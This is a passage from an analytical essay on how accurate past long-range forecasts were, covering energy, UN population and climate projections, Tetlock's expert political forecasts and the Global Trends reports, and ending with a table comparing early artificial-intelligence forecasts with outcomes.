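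Ascher's second idea, assumption drag, is that forecasters keep using core assumptions after the facts have changed. One cause is the division of labour. Lane explains in his account of the methods that energy specialists usually take their economic growth forecasts from economists and their population forecasts from demographers. These figures may be several years old by the time the energy forecast appears.

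Forecasters were somewhat slow to adjust after 1973. The forecasts that assumed continued growth put energy use in 1975 at 81 quads on average, but the actual figure was 71. In February 1975, the Energy Research and Development Administration reused three projections of total energy use from 1974, with a middle case of 174 quads in 2000. Dupree revised his forecast in 1975, but removed less than a third of the error.

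Other forecasters adjusted faster. The Institute for Energy Analysis, a research group at Oak Ridge, concluded in the 1970s that the economy and energy demand would both grow much more slowly than most analysts assumed. Even its high scenario reached only 126 quads in 2000. The forecasts in the table also tend to fall through the decade, though Hudson and Jorgenson's is a clear exception. Some forecasters therefore made better forecasts using evidence that was available within a few years of the embargo.

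Forecasters who were slow to revise their projections could reasonably have expected energy use to return to its old trend, because 1974 and 1975 were recession years and energy use normally falls in a recession.

Economists were even slower to correct their forecasts about the Soviet Union. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading American textbook, suggested that Soviet output might overtake America's as early as 1984, or more probably by 1997. The 1980 edition kept the prediction but changed the dates to 2002 and 2012, although Soviet growth had been slowing for years.

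### Can wrong assumptions excuse any failure?

Every forecast follows from its assumptions, so when a forecast fails, at least one of them must have been wrong. Ascher's conclusion may therefore be true by definition. It also gives forecasters an easy excuse. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes the agency's projections as what could happen "given specific assumptions", which include oil prices and economic growth supplied from outside. That description is honest, but anyone deciding whether to build a power station is exposed to the whole error, including the part that comes from those inputs.

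If forecasters published their assumptions, we can test whether wrong assumptions excuse their errors by replacing the assumed values with the true ones. The excuse is good if this removes most of the error. Slower growth explains about a third of the National Petroleum Council's error, and higher prices explain some of the rest. Growth explains none of the error made by Schurr's group, whose growth assumption was right. The final prices of oil and electricity do not explain Hudson and Jorgenson's error. The test cannot be used when the assumption is a general outlook, such as a belief that energy use and prosperity must rise together, because there is no number to replace.

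Assumption drag has a similar weakness, because it is much easier to identify afterwards. In 1980 an economist who still believed in cheap oil would have seemed a clear example of it, but by 1998 the inflation-adjusted price was back to about its level before the 1973 embargo.

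## Population and climate projections, with their errors split by cause

Demographers and climate scientists usually publish the inputs to their forecasts, so their errors are easier to split by cause than those of the energy forecasters. A population changes only through births, deaths and migration. Over a few decades, the Earth's average surface temperature depends mostly on a few gases and particles that scientists can measure.

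### The population of 2000

In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by a panel of American scientific advisers, put the actual number at 6.06 billion, so the projection was 3.6 per cent too high. The UN's worst later projection, from 1968, was 7 per cent too high, and none of the others missed by more than 4 per cent. The 1996 projection was still 1 per cent too high.

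The UN now estimates that about 6.15 billion people were alive in 2000. The 1958 projection was only about 2 per cent higher than that, and the 1996 projection was slightly lower. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared the UN's projections since 1968 with newer estimates for dates up to 2020. Most were within 1 or 2 per cent, and the largest error was about 5 per cent. Projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10 per cent.

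A projection of total population can be close even when the projected growth rate is wrong, because most people alive today will still be alive in 30 years. *Global 2000* projected a population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 3 per cent too high, but it also projected that the population would still be growing by 1.7 per cent a year, adding 100 million people annually. The actual growth rate was about 1.3 per cent, or roughly 80 million people a year. The total was close because the slowdown had not yet had time to affect it much.

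Projections for single countries were much less accurate. Those by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau were off by an average of 5 per cent after five years and 17 per cent after 30, according to the National Research Council. One in ten of the 30-year projections was more than 30 per cent too high, and another one in ten was more than 20 per cent too low. Projections were least accurate for small countries, with an average error over 20 years of 19 per cent for countries with fewer than a million people, compared with 4 per cent for those with more than 100 million.

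The Council also compared the projections with two simple baselines. The table gives average errors for countries after correcting the agencies' starting populations, since the baselines start from the right number.

| Years ahead | Agencies' projections | Same growth rate as in the last five years | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 17.4% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
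| 30 | 15.6% | 22.6% | 41.0% |

For the first ten years, the demographers' projections were hardly more accurate than simply extending the recent growth rate. After 30 years, their errors were about a third smaller. The comparison is a little unfair to the demographers, because the extrapolation uses growth rates that statisticians later estimated from better data. Few other long-range forecasters have shown that they could beat simple extrapolation.

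### Errors that cancelled

World totals are more accurate than country totals partly because an overestimate for one country offsets an underestimate for another. Errors in births and deaths can also offset each other. In *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, Keilman (1998) compared the UN's assumed birth and death rates with later data, and his figures show how the 1958 projection came so close. For 1950 to 1975, the projection assumed 3.2 too many births and 7.0 too many deaths a year per 1,000 people, so its population grew too slowly. For 1975 to 1990, it assumed 9.4 too many births and 6.8 too many deaths, so its population grew too fast. By 2000, the excess growth had slightly more than offset the earlier shortfall.

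Luck only partly explains why these errors offset each other. When fewer children die, parents tend to have fewer children, so a demographer who overestimates deaths is also likely to overestimate births. World3 also overestimated both, and its population curve was more accurate because the errors offset each other.

Keilman's regional averages cover ten rounds of UN projections and the years 1950 to 1990. The last column shows births minus deaths, excluding migration.

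| Region | Error in births per 1,000 people | Error in deaths per 1,000 people | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | −0.1 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Asia | +2.6 | +3.4 | −0.8 |
| Europe | +1.5 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| Soviet Union | +0.9 | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| United States and Canada | +2.5 | +0.3 | +2.2 |
| Latin America | +3.3 | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| Oceania | +1.9 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| World | +2.0 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

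The large errors in deaths for Africa and Asia come mainly from the 1958 projection, when demographers had very little data on either continent.

Planning schools and pensions required accurate projections of each age group as well as of the total population. For Europe, the United States and Canada, the UN's 15-year projections overestimated the number of children under five by 12 per cent and underestimated the number of people aged 80 or over by 12 per cent.

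### Starting data, fertility, mortality and migration

The 1968 projection was the worst since 1958, and its errors cancelled out less. From 1965 to 1990, too many births added about 5.8 per cent to the projected population and too many deaths removed about 1.4 per cent. These figures are sums of Keilman's yearly errors. The projection also started with slightly too few people, which masked the excess until about 1980. Almost all of its error therefore came from fertility. Keilman attributes much of the error to India, where the UN expected the population to grow about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than it did.

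For individual countries, the National Research Council used regressions to estimate how much of the variation in errors each cause explained by itself.

| Cause | 5-year projections | 30-year projections |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 55% | 12% |
| Fertility | 4% | 27% |
| Mortality | Very little | 6% at most |
| Migration | More than fertility and mortality together | About as much as fertility |

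The causes explain the remaining variation only jointly or not at all. These percentages show why projections were further off in some countries than in others, but not why the world total was too high. Migration cancels out worldwide, and an error that is the same in every country creates no variation between countries. Keilman's birth and death rates are better evidence for the error in the world total.

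Some projection errors came from inaccurate starting data. China's 1953 census led the UN to add 100 million people to its estimate of the population at the time. Between 1951 and 1996, UN statisticians changed their figure for the world's 1950 population seventeen times. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people when demographers had expected 123 million. Because the forecaster was wrong about the present, these mistakes are separate from technical errors and background shifts. They also contribute to errors with other causes. About half of the variation in fertility errors that the Council could explain came from not knowing how many children women were already having.

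Migration was the hardest part to forecast. In 38 per cent of cases, demographers projected a net gain from migration when a country had a net loss, or the reverse. Until its 1990 round of projections, the UN assumed no future migration for most countries. The Middle East and North Africa had the largest errors of any region, averaging nearly 25 per cent after 25 years, partly because the oil-rich states suddenly brought in large numbers of foreign workers. Higher oil prices, which also threw off the energy forecasts of the early 1970s, funded much of that hiring.

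### What demographers did not foresee

The most important surprise was how quickly fertility fell in Asia and Latin America. In both regions, the average fell from about six children per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than three by the late 1990s. This happened as more children survived, more girls went to school, more families lived in cities, and modern contraceptives became widely available. Governments often helped. In China, fertility fell by more than half in the 1970s under official pressure to marry late and have fewer children, before the one-child policy began. Fertility also fell steeply in Brazil, which had no comparable national programme.

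Reliable contraceptives were already on sale when the UN made its 1968 projection, so unforeseen technology hardly explains the error. The UN did not anticipate how many couples would want smaller families. That change was one background shift among several for World3's builders, but demographers were specifically trying to forecast it, so they have less excuse for missing it.

Forecasters sometimes underestimated birth rates instead of overestimating them. The six UN projections with starting dates from 1975 to 1985 put China's annual birth rate too low by about 1.9 births per 1,000 people. By then forecasters had seen the rate fall steeply in the 1970s, and they expected it to fall further than it did.

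HIV/AIDS was a more complete surprise, since doctors first described it in 1981. In sub-Saharan Africa, 20-year projections of life expectancy were almost five years too high. The National Research Council suggests that AIDS, weak economic growth and slow development of health services may all have contributed. AIDS had killed roughly 20 million people by 2000, but that was only about a third of one per cent of the world's population, so it barely affected the global total.

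The Soviet Union differs because the warning signs appeared early. Every projection since 1970 had assumed that life expectancy there would rise, but it stagnated, and for men it fell between 1970 and 1985. After the country broke up in 1991, deaths rose sharply, and in Russia male life expectancy dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Nobody could reasonably have predicted the date of the collapse, but after 15 years without improvement, demographers could have stopped assuming one. This looks like the assumption drag that Ascher described.

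Keilman calls the UN's projections "surprise-free", the term Kahn and Wiener had used, because the projections assume steady social and economic development. He also points out that the UN's high and low variants differed only in fertility, so the range between them did not allow for an epidemic, a wave of refugees or an inaccurate census.

Sudden shocks explain less of the total error than one might expect. The gradual fall in births caused more of the error in the world projections than wars did. The National Research Council identified about two dozen countries, including Lebanon, Liberia and Kuwait, where the yearly growth rate changed by at least 2.5 percentage points from one five-year period to the next. Errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for others, but leaving them out reduces the average error by only one or two percentage points.

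The fall in birth rates is still causing errors in population projections. The United Nations (2024) projected 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it had a decade earlier, a cut of 6 per cent, and reported that birth rates in some countries were even lower than it had anticipated.

### Seventeen climate projections

Climate scientists separate their inputs from their models more explicitly than demographers do. The main input is forcing, an imposed change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. Greenhouse gases create a positive forcing, which warms the surface, while volcanic dust and many kinds of air pollution create a negative one. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre.

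*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with the warming observed after its publication, up to 2017 or the projection's last year. As published, ten projections matched the observations, four showed too much warming and three showed too little.

The researchers then allowed for wrong inputs. Rerunning such old models would have been difficult, so they compared each projection's warming per unit of forcing with the real world's. In a projection, this ratio depends mainly on the model's physics. Of the 17 projections, 14 now matched observations. Five that had failed now passed, but the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which had passed, now failed. His model was too sensitive and his forcing too low, and the two errors had cancelled in the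 earlier comparison.

Several other projections from the 1970s were right partly for the same reason. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made the surface warm too fast, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it warm too slowly. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's authors, calls the most accurate early forecast, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous" in Gavin Schmidt (2019), *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*

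The increase from 10 matches to 14 overstates how much the correction helped. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no warming. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Some projections improved a great deal, but others got worse because the correction removed errors that had been offsetting others. The real forcing is also uncertain, mainly because the effect of air pollution is hard to measure. This uncertainty widens the margin of error, which makes it easier for a projection to match.

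"No warming" was a sensible baseline in 1970, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, but a weak one by 1990. Temperatures rose by a little under 0.2 degrees Celsius a decade between 1970 and 1990 and at about the same pace over the next 25 years. Extending that trend from 1990 would therefore have worked very well, though only physics gave a reason to expect it to continue.

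### Hansen's 1988 forecast, part by part

The best-known of these projections came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun. Hansen's group published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. By 2017, Scenario B had overestimated the warming since publication by about 54 per cent and the growth in climate forcing by 27 per cent.

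Warming is forcing multiplied by the warming per unit of forcing, so logarithms can split the error in a warming projection between those two factors, just as they split energy use into output and intensity.

| | Overestimate | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | 27% | 55% |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 21% | 45% |
| Warming | 54% | 100% |

Wrong inputs account for a little more than half of the error. Hausfather and colleagues count the corrected projection as a match because the remaining error of 21 per cent is within the margin of uncertainty. More than a third of this remainder probably arises because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which rises more slowly. Hansen's model was also more sensitive than most modern estimates, so part of the remainder is likely to be an error in the model's physics.

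Hansen's group was nearly right about carbon dioxide. Most of the excess forcing came from methane and from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, the group designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs. Skeptical Science's *Hansen 1988 Update* shows that the treaty worked well. The air contained slightly less of one major CFC in 2010 than in 1988, although Scenario B had assumed continued growth. This was a background shift, which governments made mainly to protect the ozone layer, with the climate as a side benefit.

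Methane is harder to explain. Its concentration rose more and more slowly in the 1990s, levelled off for several years, and then rose again. The Soviet collapse may have contributed to the slowdown, because gas production and cattle herds shrank in the former Soviet republics, but scientists still disagree about how much.

The effect of the Soviet collapse on carbon dioxide is easier to estimate, and the better test is the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), from 1990. Zaragoza Comendador (2020), in a guest post on a climate blog, calculates that the report's "business as usual" scenario overestimated the rise in carbon dioxide from 1990 to 2018 by about 25 per cent, or 13 to 14 parts per million. Emissions from the former Soviet republics fell by about 40 per cent in the 1990s and never fully recovered. If they had stayed at their 1990 level, the air in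 2018 would have held very roughly 2 parts per million more carbon dioxide. The collapse can therefore explain only a small part of the error, and rapid growth in China later added far more carbon dioxide than the collapse had removed.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. does not accept the correction as a defence. In a comment below Schmidt's article, he wrote that the study had confirmed that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He agrees that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but thinks the published forecasts should still be compared with actual temperatures. That is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the whole gap between the two as evidence against the physics.

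### Why the IPCC scored 7 per cent

Mullins gives the IPCC's 1990 report a success rate of 6.7 per cent, probably a mistake for 27 per cent. Even 27 per cent is low for a report that did well in the climate study, where its skill score was 0.63 as published and 0.86 after correction, one of the highest in the study.

The skill scores suggest that the error came from the forcing inputs. The projected warming was about 37 per cent too fast (a skill score of 0.63), while the projected forcing grew 55 per cent too fast. The projected warming per unit of forcing must therefore have been slightly too low, which offset part of the error from the inputs.

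Some of those inputs were political, such as the business-as-usual scenario's assumption that countries would only partly comply with the Montreal Protocol. Countries instead tightened the treaty several times, and all of them eventually joined. The IPCC also published three scenarios with stricter emissions controls, in which the world warmed by 0.1 to 0.2 degrees a decade, compared with 0.3 under business as usual. The actual rate was close to 0.2 degrees, within the range of the four scenarios.

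Mullins's method could not give credit for any of this. Her rules told the team how to handle forecasts that depended on a condition, but the team still had to score each forecast as a hit or a miss and could not correct an input. If a warming forecast depends on emissions that did not occur, a miss shows only that the condition and the mechanism were not both right. One wrong input can also make several such forecasts fail together, which has a large effect on the percentage in a sample of only 15.

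Unmet conditions explain only part of the low score. Her rule about timing also counted the IPCC's range for carbon dioxide in 2010 as a miss, even though the range was correct. The score is therefore weak evidence about either the IPCC's scientists or climate models. It is somewhat better evidence that people who read the business-as-usual scenario as a plain prediction expected too much warming.

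### Where the split stops working

Even in climate science, the result depends on where one draws the line between inputs and mechanism. Hausfather and colleagues treated the amount of each gas in the air as an input, but the amount of carbon dioxide depends partly on how much the oceans and forests absorb, which is a scientific question. If the IPCC overestimated carbon dioxide because its scientists misjudged that absorption, correcting for the inputs counts a scientific error as a political one. A test that started from emissions would be stricter because it would include that error.

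The correction also assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing. In Hansen's low scenario, forcing stops growing after 2000, but the surface keeps warming because the oceans are still responding to the earlier increase. The low scenario failed the corrected test and the other two passed, although all three came from the same model, so the failure is better evidence of a flaw in the test than of a flaw in the model.

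The arithmetic of births, deaths and migration behind population projections is exact, but it does not explain why people have children. Demographers can show that most of the error in the 1968 projection came from births. They cannot put the actual incomes, schooling and laws of the following 30 years into an equation and check whether it gives the right birth rate, as a physicist can with carbon dioxide and temperature.

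Fully splitting a forecast's error by cause requires a well-understood mechanism and inputs that can be separated from it. Climate physics comes close to meeting these conditions because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it and whatever they believe about the future. Most technology forecasts are far from meeting them. For example, nobody can rerun RAND's forecast of a lunar base with NASA's actual budget, because the panel never recorded how much money it thought a base would take.

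## Experts' 25-year probabilities for political change

Most forecasters of the period never recorded how confident they were, but the American psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to do so. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts and about 28,000 predictions, and it made the dart-throwing chimpanzee, which stands for random guessing, a standard comparison for pundits. When the experts said they were 80 or 90 per cent sure, they were often right only 60 or 70 per cent of the time, according to The Washington Times (2012). Simple extrapolation was also more accurate than the experts.

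However, the book contains little evidence about long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy points out that most of the book's "long-term" forecasts looked three to five years ahead, and that none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. Tetlock had to wait until 2022 for those. Tetlock, Karvetski and two colleagues reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

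### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about 21 potential nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. Both groups estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether part of a country would break away or a border between two countries would move.

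Tetlock counted people as specialists if they said they had worked or published on the subject. Four people qualified on nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and nine qualified on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Most people spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round very small chances down to zero. As a result, 65 per cent of all answers were zero.

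### Scoring a probability

Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gave Pakistan a 70 per cent chance of testing a nuclear weapon scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, because Pakistan did test one. The same forecast for Iran, which did not, scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

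Forecasters can expect the best score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 100 per cent can expect 0.30.

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they rate at 70 per cent happen, but calibration alone shows little skill. About 12 per cent of the nuclear candidates tested a weapon within 25 years, so a person who gave every candidate a 12 per cent chance would have been well calibrated without being able to tell Pakistan from Sweden. The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not.

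Both groups were well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically about five percentage points away from actual frequencies. This result is less impressive because so many of the answers were zeros for countries that few people expected to build a nuclear bomb.

### Specialists against generalists

The table compares the average Brier scores with two baselines. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every candidate a probability equal to the actual rate of change for that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

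| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | "No change" | Actual rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
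| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists clearly did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but their knowledge gave them no advantage on borders. When a candidate did go nuclear, 68 per cent of the specialists' answers had put the chance above 50 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of the generalists'. When a border did change, the figures were 35 and 28 per cent, so both groups usually thought the change unlikely.

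Forecasts on both subjects score worse at 25 years than at five, partly because more happens in the longer period. The comparison with the actual-rate baseline allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the baseline's at five years but only about a tenth smaller at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists only matched the baseline at five years, when there was almost nothing to predict, but their errors were half the baseline's at 25.

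Another measure leads to the same conclusion. It is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors report that nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 98 per cent at five years to 97 at 25, and generalists' from 93 to 89. On borders, scores fell from 86 to about 75 per cent.

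The reply also gives the average 25-year probabilities for individual countries, combining the 1988 and 1997 answers.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Tested a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | 1998 |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | 1998 |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |

Generalists hardly distinguished Iraq from Pakistan. Etel Solingen, one of the commentators, suspects they reasoned from a general theory that a threatened country able to build a bomb will eventually build one. The theory leaves out sanctions, alliances and domestic politics. In 1997, one forecaster who considered these factors wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later.

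In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast suggests that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the subject is technical and outsiders underestimate how hard they are to build. That seems right, but another, simpler reason is that one person can follow twenty possible nuclear programmes, whereas hardly anyone is an expert on Quebec, Kashmir and the Ethiopian border at once.

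### If history had gone slightly differently

Iran could easily have built a bomb by 2022, and a critic might say the specialists were lucky it did not. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored the forecasts with some outcomes changed. They asked colleagues which countries might plausibly have ended up with a different nuclear status, and only Iran seemed at least moderately plausible.

Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' lead, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had thought an Iranian bomb more likely than the generalists had. Also counting Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers reduced the lead to 0.36. For the border forecasts, the researchers treated Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan, one at a time, as if each had become independent, and still found no significant difference between the groups.

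Assuming that a nuclear war had broken out did reverse the result. In 1997 Tetlock had also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put the chance at 5 per cent within ten years, and generalists at 13 per cent. If a nuclear war had broken out in that time, the specialists' average score on the question would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Specialists would therefore keep their lead after a surprise they had worried about, but not after one they had dismissed. Nobody can tell from the outcome which group had the better estimate of the risk of war.

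### How many events were there?

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance". They say the results do not extend to subjects that change faster, such as who will be president.

A more serious weakness is the small number of events. The nuclear results come from 126 combinations of candidate country, survey year and forecast horizon, and the candidate went nuclear in ten of them. Pakistan accounts for five of the ten, North Korea for three and India for two. Pakistan tested its weapons about two weeks after India and in response to it, so the ten cases come from roughly two independent developments. The researchers' significance tests, like Mullins's, do not account for such links, so they overstate how certain the specialists' lead is. The countries that did not go nuclear also count as evidence, but many of them were easy to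 predict.

The border questions have the same problem. Of the nine that ended in a change, three involved Ethiopia, three were between former Soviet republics, two were in the former Yugoslavia and one involved Sudan. A forecaster who misjudged the Soviet break-up could have missed three changes through that one mistake.

The study also extrapolates its fitted curves to longer horizons. They suggest that after a little over 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 per cent every time, while nuclear specialists would still do much better than that after 100 years. This is little more than a guess, because the curves were fitted to only three horizons.

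### The US government's Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-term analysis for the American intelligence agencies, published its own forecasts in the same period, without probabilities. *Global Trends 2010* (1997) grew out of conferences with academics, journalists and businesspeople. The Council described what it thought most likely and did not try to forecast surprises, on the grounds that "genuine discontinuities" are rare, although the Soviet Union had ceased to exist little more than five years earlier. Kahn and Wiener had taken the same "surprise-free" approach. For *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the Council extrapolated trends in population and resources, in which it had fairly high confidence, and relied on expert opinion for the rest.

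| Report | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Over 7 billion people, about half of them in cities | Just under 7 billion, about half in cities |
| 2010 | Mexico's ruling party loses its dominance | It lost the presidency in 2000 |
| 2010 | Saddam Hussein no longer rules Iraq | Correct, because the United States invaded in 2003 |
| 2010 | North Korea changes, ending military tension, within 15 years | No |
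| 2010 | Russia remains economically weak | Its output nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008 |
| 2015 | 7.2 billion people | About 7.4 billion |
| 2015 | World energy demand rises by 50 per cent | It rose by about 40 per cent |
| 2015 | AIDS makes Africa's prospects even worse | AIDS deaths fell after the mid-2000s, as drugs became cheap |

The population figures were again the most accurate. The worst miss was on North Korea, and it was avoidable, since Tetlock's nuclear specialists rated a North Korean bomb as more likely than not at about the same time.

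The Council reissued the first report in November 1997, four months into the Asian financial crisis, and wrote that the report's judgments "still stand". Three years later it admitted that it had not foreseen the crisis.

The best-known complaint about the second report is that it did not predict the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Washington Times says it mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. That is a little unfair, because the report warns that states or other groups would threaten the US homeland mainly by unconventional methods. It also lists a long American downturn among the risks to world growth, which partly covers the financial crisis of 2008. But the report lists these dangers without probabilities, so the list can hardly be wrong and doesn't help readers decide which to prepare for.

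Opinions of the reports differ widely. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the Council in 2015, later concluded that the authors had done "pretty well" in their forecasts for that year but had projected too much in straight lines (Treverton 2021, *Global Trends*). The newsletter NightWatch, in a review carried by Townhall (2012), found it hard to imagine an assessment as wrong as the one for 2010.

The Council commissioned an academic study of the first four reports, which is the closest thing to a systematic review. The study's summary, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, says the reports got the direction of change right, with China rising and Russia declining, but tended to underestimate its speed. The reviewers also wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks. Their praise is debatable, given Russia's recovery after 1998, and the summary does not count hits and misses. In a 2022 review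 of a later report in the series for Political Science Quarterly, James Wirtz and Roger George wrote that scholars had spent relatively little time studying why such forecasts succeed or fail.

### The Soviet collapse

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 spoiled more forecasts than any other political event of the period. It affected forecasts of world output, life expectancy and carbon emissions, among others, and it changed Tetlock's list of questions. Nobody in 1988 had judged whether Ukraine or Kazakhstan would become nuclear powers, because neither was an independent country. Both inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and later gave them up.

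American intelligence agencies knew the Soviet system was in trouble. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* defends them on this point and notes that a 1985 estimate forecast stability for only five years, a period that ended just before the collapse. The estimate of November 1989, quoted by Alpha History, covered the next two years and described Gorbachev's position as "relatively secure". The Soviet Union outlasted that period by about a month, although plotters had briefly overthrown Gorbachev in August 1991. By November 1990, according to the list of estimates in the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, the agencies were forecasting only one year ahead. Each estimate was partly right about its short period, but none was a long-range forecast.

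A few people predicted the Soviet collapse long in advance. The dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote in 1969 that the Soviet Union would probably break up in the early 1980s, after a war with China. He was about seven years early and wrong about the war, so his forecast would count as a miss under Mullins's rule.

No published long-range forecast seems to have given the Soviet Union's collapse a probability. Tetlock came closest in 1988, when he asked Soviet specialists about the Communist Party's hold on power five years later. By his account, nearly half expected the party to be firmly in control in 1993. But five years is too short to count as long-range, and the party could have lost power without the country breaking up.

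Assigning a probability to political change would not have made most forecasts much more accurate. If Leontief's team had given the Soviet collapse a 10 per cent chance and had known what would follow, averaging the two outcomes would have lowered its forecast of the Soviet share of world output from 15.4 to 14 per cent. The true figure was 1.1 per cent. But readers would have been warned that the forecast depended on the country's survival.

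The Soviet collapse also made some forecasts impossible to check. An assessor can add up the populations or steel output of the 15 successor states, but cannot check whether the Soviet economy overtook America's by 2012, as Paul Samuelson's textbook had suggested it might. Leaving such forecasts out of the count makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it removes the cases in which they wrongly assumed the country would last.

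Conditional forecasts are also hard to judge when their condition is not met. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast calls the forecast "actually quite accurate" because the condition was not met and the major powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace, but it is safer to call the forecast untested.

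## What forecasters before 2000 expected of artificial intelligence

Computing forecasts had the best record in several of the audits. Albright's panel, for example, judged 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts correct. But forecasts that computers would understand speech, translate, diagnose illness and replace much of the office workforce did far worse.

In 1964, RAND's automation panel considered 25 developments, from teaching machines to robot refuse collectors. Kahn and Wiener thought in 1967 that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass some of the most human-like intellectual abilities, perhaps including creative ones. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports a Delphi survey of 41 AI experts, including members of the field's international conference council,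 on when a set of imaginary products would reach the prototype stage and the market. Most of the prototype dates fell between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. The same researchers also described the results in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974).

The table compares some of these forecasts, and several from Japan's surveys, with what happened. Where the table gives a range for RAND, the median appears only on a chart, so the dates come from the order of the items and the panel's descriptions of 1984 and 2000. The last two columns are approximate because few of these technologies arrived in a single year.

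| Item | Forecasters | Forecast date | First usable | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores linked to banks to check credit | RAND, 1964 | 1974 or 1975 | 1970s | 1980s |
| Automated search of legal information | RAND, 1964 | 1975 to 1979 | 1973 | 1980s, by lawyers |
| Worldwide travel reservations | Japan, 1971 | 1980 | 1970s | 1980s by agents, about 2000 by travellers |
| Direct access to overseas databanks | Japan, 1971 | 1987 | Early 1980s | Late 1990s |
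| Electronic library of text, pictures and film | Japan, 1992 | 2005 | Late 1990s | Late 2000s |
| Automatic translation | RAND, 1964 | 1972 | 1977, for weather bulletins | 2000s if rough, late 2010s if fluent |
| Automatic medical diagnosis | AI experts, 1973 | Prototype about 1980 | 1970s, in trials | 2020s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed | AI experts, 1973 | Prototype in mid-1980s | 1997 | 2010s |
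| Robot tutor | AI experts, 1973 | Prototype in early 1980s | 1990s, in single subjects | 2020s |
| Robot that sees and does varied assembly work | AI experts, 1973 | Prototype about 1980 | 1980s, for set tasks | Not yet for varied work |
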